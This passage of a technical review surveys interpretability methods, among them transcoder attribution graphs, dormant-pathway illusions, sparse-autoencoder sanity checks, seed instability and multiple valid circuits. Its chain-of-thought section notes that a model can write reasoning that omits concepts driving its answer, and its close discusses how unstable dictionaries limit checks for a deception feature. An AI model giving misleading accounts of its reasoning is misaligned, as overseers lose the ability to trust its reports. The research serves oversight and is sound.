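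The shorter path may not be the one the model takes. Ameisen and colleagues had a model complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". The ordinary transcoders showed a chain of Copenhagen features in successive layers, with Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the Copenhagen chain into features in the first layer and did not show the reinforcement. If the original model contains that reinforcement, the simpler graph is unfaithful. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated the same kind of shortcut in a toy network whose true steps were known. A transcoder can therefore get a higher replacement score by describing the model less faithfully.

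The full graphs are too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues usually cut about 90% of the nodes, which lowers completeness by about 20%. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and a version with 27 nodes had 0.58.

### Checking a graph on the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing features in the original model. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph showed one path from "sport" that promoted sports in general and another from the name that promoted basketball. Suppressing either group of features greatly reduced the model's preference for "basketball" but affected the other group much less, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

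In Claude 3.5 Haiku's calculation of 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 but hardly changed the features for the approximate size of the sum. The model would give 98 if it added 9 to itself for the last digit. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to itself would suggest 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

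They also removed each feature in the graph in turn, across 20 prompts, and measured the effect on later features. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model and compared how the activations shifted. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

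Some of this agreement is built into the design. When one feature feeds directly into another, the graph already contains the fixed weights that determine the effect, so the experiment is almost certain to confirm it. The informative cases are indirect effects, in which one feature changes a second, which then changes a third. The experiments also keep the attention patterns fixed, so they can't test how the model computes them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose answer (B), 1945, for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for text following "(b)" but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

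### States the model never enters

To change a prediction noticeably, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values. Transcoder features are never negative in normal use, so the model's response may reveal little about how the model behaves on ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such large changes are needed because the features they changed capture only part of a mechanism, and the rest keeps working.

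Swaps avoid arbitrary values, but they can still create impossible combinations. In the loan network, a swap can make both numbers of the activation positive, a combination no applicant can produce. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) draws on a distinction between harmless and pernicious departures from natural activations. Harmless departures lie in directions that don't affect behaviour, while pernicious ones activate normally inactive routes through the network. Checking that the altered activation has a normal size does not rule out pernicious departures. A swap along one direction can activate such a route even though it never moves the activation further than the distance between the base and source activations.

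### The dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues show how this happens in a network with one input, three hidden units and one output. The hidden units are h = (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries x from input to output.

Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap produces the source's output for any two inputs, although neither unit contributes to the output in a normal run. It transfers the difference between the inputs from the first unit to the second, which can change the output.

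Distributed alignment search looks for directions whose swaps have the desired effect, so it can easily find one like this. Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, then mention John again and stop just before naming the person he gives something to. The next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model passes on the position of the repeated name, and the feed-forward layer in question seemed to play almost no part. The model normally gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. The table shows how much of that gap, measured in log-odds, disappeared when they swapped in the position from a sentence with the names reversed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name became more likely than the right one on average.

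| What they swapped | Preference removed | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that can affect later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it not ignored by the next step tested | 127.5% | 63.1% |

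In the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to, the learned direction keeps most of its effect after removal of its disconnected part, which can't influence anything downstream. Makelov and colleagues confirmed this direction's role with further experiments. In the feed-forward layer, swapping one direction has a large effect, although swapping the entire layer has almost none. At least 2,304 of that layer's 3,072 dimensions are disconnected, which leaves plenty of room for directions with a disconnected part.

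Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the comparison with the connected part also rejects good directions. In the toy network, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), and its connected part, the part that the output depends on, is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with that shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the usual formula for a swap requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length gives 5 again. The connected part of the suspect direction then gives 5 too, so the comparison can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

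Both sides accept that the toy network has no uniquely correct description, since rotating its hidden units can make the suspect direction play the third unit's role. They disagree more about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues regard reversing 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find any structure, and contrast it with scores of around 85% in their own work on the language model Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that several components often contribute to the same function, so a component that removes half of the preference matters even if it alone rarely reverses the answer. Wu and colleagues would also treat a confirmed case as a discovery about the network's latent structure, not as an illusion.

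On faithfulness, Makelov and colleagues have the better argument, because a route that carries nothing in normal runs is not part of the computation that produces the model's answers. *Whose Effect Is It?* suggests a warning sign: swapping a learned direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole activation at the same place. The sign isn't conclusive, because the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also has a larger effect than the full swap.

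### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations and similar linear changes of coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and some concepts may be represented nonlinearly in the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction such as linearity, almost any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task.

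The theorem assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output, and that the network has enough neurons in a suitable order. The set of possible inputs must also be countable, as it is for text. For example, each of the adding network's 1,000 inputs has its own activation, so a flexible enough mapping can recognise each one and relabel it with x + y and z. After a swap, the mapping can turn the new pair of labels into whatever activation makes the network output their sum. The mapping then does all the addition, and the network itself may work in a completely different way.

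Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear mappings worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, while nonlinear mappings were nearly perfect in every layer. With nonlinear mappings, even networks with random weights reached an IIA above 80% on this yes-or-no task. For the task with Mary and John, the researchers used small Pythia language models and an algorithm that checks the order of the names. The mappings reached 100% even on models with random weights.

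Even with flexible mappings, IIA stayed around 50% for the hypothesis that the network stores the first object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a mapping that was still too small. More importantly, mappings trained on one set of names failed on sentences with other names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that a researcher can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

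Testing on new names is therefore a good defence. So is restricting the mapping to linear functions, whose scores rose as the largest Pythia model learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues can't formally justify preferring linear mappings. These mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Control tasks revealed a similar problem with probes, since a powerful probe could memorize the answers. Intervening on the model doesn't remove this problem if the researcher also trains the mapping that determines what to change.

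### Chain of thought and shared concepts

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare the concepts active when a model answers directly with those active when it answers after reasoning. They use only questions on which the two answers agree, and read both activations at the answer position with the same sparse autoencoder.

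Three measures describe the overlap. The first is the cosine similarity between the two lists of feature values. The second is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The third takes the features active in the direct run and divides their strength after reasoning by their strength in the direct run.

To find out whether the shared features matter, Wang and colleagues remove them from the direct run and measure how much less likely the answer becomes:

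Δp = P(answer | original activation) − P(answer | activation without the shared features).

Across five models and four sets of questions, removing the shared features usually lowered the answer's probability substantially. Removing the same number of unshared features had almost no effect, even when Wang and colleagues made the change to the activation equally large. Removing the strongest features did only slightly more damage than removing the shared ones.

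The amount of overlap poorly predicted this effect. Among cases with above-median cosine similarity, 54% also had an above-median Δp, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. The effect varied by layer, differing by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers in Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the average across layers or the highest value, but the highest value will overstate the effect for a model whose shared features matter in only a few layers.

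A large Δp shows that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after reasoning. It doesn't show that the written steps led to the answer, because the experiment leaves the written reasoning unchanged. A model could use the same features in both runs and still write a misleading account of them. When Wang and colleagues compared descriptions of the shared features with the written reasoning, they found that some concepts with a large effect on the answer never appeared in the text.

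## Different explanations with equal scores

A flexible enough mapping can pass an intervention test even on a network with random weights, so more than one explanation can get a perfect score. This problem is easiest to study when researchers already know the right answer, so they choose a set of features, build artificial activations from them and check whether a dictionary recovers those features.

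### Artificial activations

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and used them as the true features. They made each artificial activation by summing about 20 of these directions in varying amounts, then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on the activations. Each dictionary had 3,200 entries, with about 20 active at a time, so its size and sparsity matched those of the true features. The designs were TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active entries over a batch, not the number for each activation. Matryoshka trains nested portions of the dictionary, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself.

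When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, counting a feature as recovered if some dictionary entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. TopK's result means the activations evidently contained enough information to identify the features, but the other designs learned different dictionaries.

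In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in 1 in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly always the most common ones. The rest occurred too rarely to affect explained variance much. The most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%.

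These recovery rates probably don't carry over to language models. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature and its nearest neighbour have a cosine similarity of about 0.36, which makes them easy to confuse. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a less crowded test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and a typical nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Some features in their test tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies in which "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is.

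Reconstruction quality was again a poor indicator of how well a dictionary's entries matched the true features. Matching Pursuit, a design that picks entries one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction, but its entries matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka had the best matches despite poor reconstruction. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which made the features overlap more, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance while its entries matched the features less well. It was apparently using accidental overlaps between features to reduce its error.

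Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark. A TopK dictionary with 20 active entries and a BatchTopK dictionary with 100 explained almost the same share of the variance, 89.7% and 89.1%. The average similarity between a true feature and its closest entry was 0.64 for the first and 0.49 for the second.

The best dictionary's entries detected their closest features with an average F1 of about 0.88, while probes trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the dictionaries only 4,096 entries for 16,384 features because they assume that dictionaries for language models are also too small. They argue that a design that fails when every feature is a direction has little chance of working on a real model, where some features may not be directions.

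### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with versions whose training was restricted. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and only the encoder learns. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can change only the threshold at which each entry becomes active and the direction it adds. A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

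The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active entries, on one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best entry for a concept. Editing is the RAVEL score for changing one attribute while leaving the others unchanged.

| Dictionary | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: explained variance | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
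|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 72.0% | 80.5% | 76.6% | 53.3% |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 69.9% | 75.2% | 51.9% |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 55.4% | 42.6% | 68.9% | 49.1% |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 64.1% | 42.4% | 71.3% | 49.2% |

Freezing the decoder clearly damages reconstruction. JumpReLU dictionaries on Gemma show the same drop, from 85% to 58%. These figures slightly overstate how well random directions perform, because the frozen directions were drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. With directions drawn uniformly, the BatchTopK version explained only 43%.

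The soft-frozen decoder comes much closer to the fully trained dictionary. Its descriptions on Gemma were also nearly as good. A language model using them predicted whether an entry was active with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the fully trained dictionary and 50% for guessing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of entries had descriptions that scored above 70%.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the constrained versions match the trained ones, but their summary reports the best constrained version for each measure, and no single version reaches all of those figures. Across both models, the fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. The editing scores for Llama are also weak evidence on whether a random dictionary can match a trained one. Changing nothing would score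 about 50%, and the trained dictionary scored close to that, so it had barely isolated any attributes itself.

### How much a constrained direction can learn

The case against the standard measures depends mostly on the soft-frozen decoder, which Korznikov and colleagues describe as nearly random. They calculate that the chance of a given feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They infer that the dictionary must perform well by combining almost fixed random directions.

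The calculation is sound, but the inference doesn't follow. Let s be an entry's starting direction and t a feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction

d = 0.8s + 0.6t

also has length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its similarity to the start is 0.8, so it satisfies the constraint, and its similarity to the feature is 0.6. For comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. An entry can therefore learn a great deal about a feature while remaining "near random".

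Training can also adjust whichever entry starts closest to a feature. Among 73,728 random starting directions, the closest to any given feature has a similarity of about 0.09 with it, which training can raise to 0.67. Several entries can together approximate a feature as well. If five entries with unrelated starting directions all tilt towards the same feature as far as they can, the sum of their directions has a similarity of 0.86 with it.

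Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. With the limit at 0.95, explained variance fell to 69%, probing to 64% and editing to 68%. An entry can then reach a similarity of at most 0.31 with a feature at right angles to its starting direction, but that is still about 15 times the typical value for random directions.

A frozen or soft-frozen decoder is paired with a fully trained encoder. Descriptions and probes depend on when an entry is active, which the encoder determines, so a good description of such an entry may describe something the encoder learned. The frozen encoder is the better test of random activity, and its descriptions and probing scores on Gemma are clearly worse.

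In the soft-frozen dictionary, no entry can come much closer than 0.67 to a typical feature, yet its description and editing scores are about as good as those of a dictionary free to match the feature exactly. These scores therefore can't establish that an entry points in the direction the model uses. Probing depends even less on the decoder, since freezing the directions completely lowered the probing score by only three percentage points on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders in general, and recommend training the constrained versions alongside any new design.

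### Transformers with random weights

Another check randomizes the model instead of the dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For each dictionary, a language model described 100 entries and used the descriptions to judge whether tokens had been highlighted correctly.

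In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest model, where the random versions scored relatively badly. Scores fell to near chance in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random input vector.

The control suggests that descriptions can score high because even a random network, which has learned nothing about cats, turns the same word into similar activations each time. If an input is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sum of the same features in new directions. A dictionary can then recover an entry for the word "cat", and "the word 'cat'" accurately describes that entry. The high score is therefore not evidence of something the network learned.

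Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how widely an entry's activity spreads over different tokens. If p<sub>t</sub> is the share of the activity that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p<sub>t</sub> log₂ p<sub>t</sub>.

An entry active only on "cat" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later features are more abstract. In the random models, entropy tended to be lower, with entries tied to one or a few tokens. Entropy alone doesn't measure abstractness, though, because the meaningless control had high entropy throughout.

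Heap and colleagues don't claim that dictionaries find nothing extra in trained models, and they cite earlier work that found differences. In that work, description scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and dictionaries extracted far more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. A random copy is therefore a useful baseline, and the important measurement is how far the trained model's results exceed it.

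### The same data, a different seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed. They paired the entries of two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize average similarity. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both led to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

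Two TopK dictionaries trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M with different random seeds, each with about 33,000 entries, shared 42% of their entries. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with 131,000 entries shared 30%. Across nine seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a dictionary's entries had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared entries had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The entry paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. A researcher who had only the second dictionary might never have learned that an entry like the first was possible.

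The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Overlap was higher for ReLU dictionaries with a sparsity penalty, and in earlier studies of smaller ones on GPT-2, more than 90% of entries were shared. In the Pythia experiments, longer training increased the overlap, while more entries or more active entries reduced it. The most frequently active entries also tended to appear with every seed.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead. Dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B trained on only 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million. But just 2% of their entries closely matched entries in the 500-million-token dictionary, rising to 29% at 50 million tokens, so the features were still changing long after reconstruction quality had leveled off.

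The entries may differ even though they describe the same information. For example, four perpendicular directions can be replaced by four others that span the same space, each with an absolute similarity of only 0.5 to every original, so no pair would count as shared. Ghosh and colleagues report that Gerasimov and colleagues found something like this in real dictionaries: unstable entries contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that recur from seed to seed. This reassures anyone who wants to know which information is present, but it doesn't help someone who has named each entry, because the names refer to individual directions.

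### Larger and smaller dictionaries

A researcher also has to choose the number of entries in a dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries on one layer of GPT-2 small. The two largest recovered 97.8% and 98.0% of the model's loss, although one had twice as many entries as the other.

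Researchers compared dictionaries by inserting entries from a larger one into a smaller one. Some entries improved the reconstruction, so they carried information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others made it worse because they duplicated existing entries, and these had to be swapped in for the duplicates rather than added. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest.

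A larger dictionary can combine existing features as well as add missing ones. Suppose objects come in three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries describes a blue square using two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, so it needs only one entry per object, which the sparsity penalty favours.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. The second autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to represent each direction. It split an "Einstein" entry into parts that included scientists, Germany, famous people and words starting with a capital E. Its entries explained 55% of the variance in the directions. A language model shown descriptions of the parts identified the original entry from five candidates 73% of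 the time. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advise choosing the size that suits the task.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue for a unique list of features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from some true dictionary, and that the features occur in every combination of K, with strengths that vary freely. They prove that no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K entries at a time. A dictionary with fewer entries in total must sometimes use at least 2K at once.

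The colours and shapes example shows how much the theorem depends on its assumptions. A single "blue square" entry can describe blue and square at equal strength, but not blue at strength 1 and square at strength 2, so the nine-entry dictionary fails if strengths vary freely. The theorem doesn't apply if strengths hardly vary, or if no object is ever both red and blue. How closely real features meet the theorem's assumptions is an empirical question.

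Peng and colleagues also prove that dictionaries too small to hold every feature should recover the most common ones if the number of active entries is suitable. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, whereas principal component analysis mostly yielded no shared features. Some broad features disappeared as dictionaries grew, apparently splitting into narrower ones, but returned at the largest sizes.

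This is good evidence that many features don't depend on the researcher's choice of dictionary size. It doesn't directly refute the earlier results, because embeddings may be tidier than a language model's activations at each token. The studies agree more than their titles suggest, since common features tend to recur and rare ones depend more on how the dictionary was made. The recurrence of a feature also doesn't prove that the network uses it.

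### Many circuits in one small network

The same problem arises for explanations of a whole computation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough for them to enumerate its circuits, the parts that might compute XOR on their own.

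They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they looked for ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every unit so that the gates matched the activations. They found 45,543 such assignments in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

Several explanations can fit the same activations. Suppose a network that computes XOR has two units that each output the number of true inputs (0, 1 or 2). A researcher can read either unit as OR by counting outputs above 0.5 as true, or as AND by counting outputs above 1.5 as true. XOR is "OR but not AND", so the first unit could be the OR and the second the AND, or the reverse, and both readings fit every input.

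Méloux and colleagues also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where each might be implemented. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Interchange interventions change the network's internal activations, so the ambiguity isn't limited to tests that only compare outputs.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

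XOR is an extreme case because it has only four combinations of inputs, even with the random noise that the researchers added. A language model has to handle far more varied inputs, and the result for several gates suggests that variety reduces the number of valid explanations, though perhaps not to one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

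### One explanation or several

Scientists often accept more than one explanation of the same thing. Méloux et al. give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations make identical predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good if it helps people predict or control the network, and more than one explanation can do this. Méloux et al. apply this view to the dispute between Makelov et al. and Wu et al. about dormant pathways. If the goal is control, a direction that changes the output as intended is good enough, even if the network doesn't normally use it.

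The comparison with mechanics works for explanations that differ in level of detail. "Scientist" and "Einstein" can both correctly describe the same activation, and researchers who need to detect physicists may prefer a different dictionary from those who need to detect occupations. The comparison works less well for two circuits that give a particular unit different roles. Even if both have passed the same tests so far, they may not be equivalent, because they can predict different results for an experiment that nobody has run yet.

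Sometimes a better description removes the conflict. In the example with two identical units, neither unit specifically computes OR or AND, because both count the true inputs. When two circuits each work alone, a fuller description may be that the network has two routes to the answer. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that would also require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They found that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't narrow the choice to one, because many are about equally simple.

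Whether uniqueness matters therefore depends on the claim. Someone who uses a feature to steer a model needs only a feature that works. Showing that something is absent is much harder. Paulo and Belrose quote the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and use the list to check that the model will never lie. A dictionary without a deception feature can't support that conclusion if retraining the dictionary with another seed might produce such a feature.
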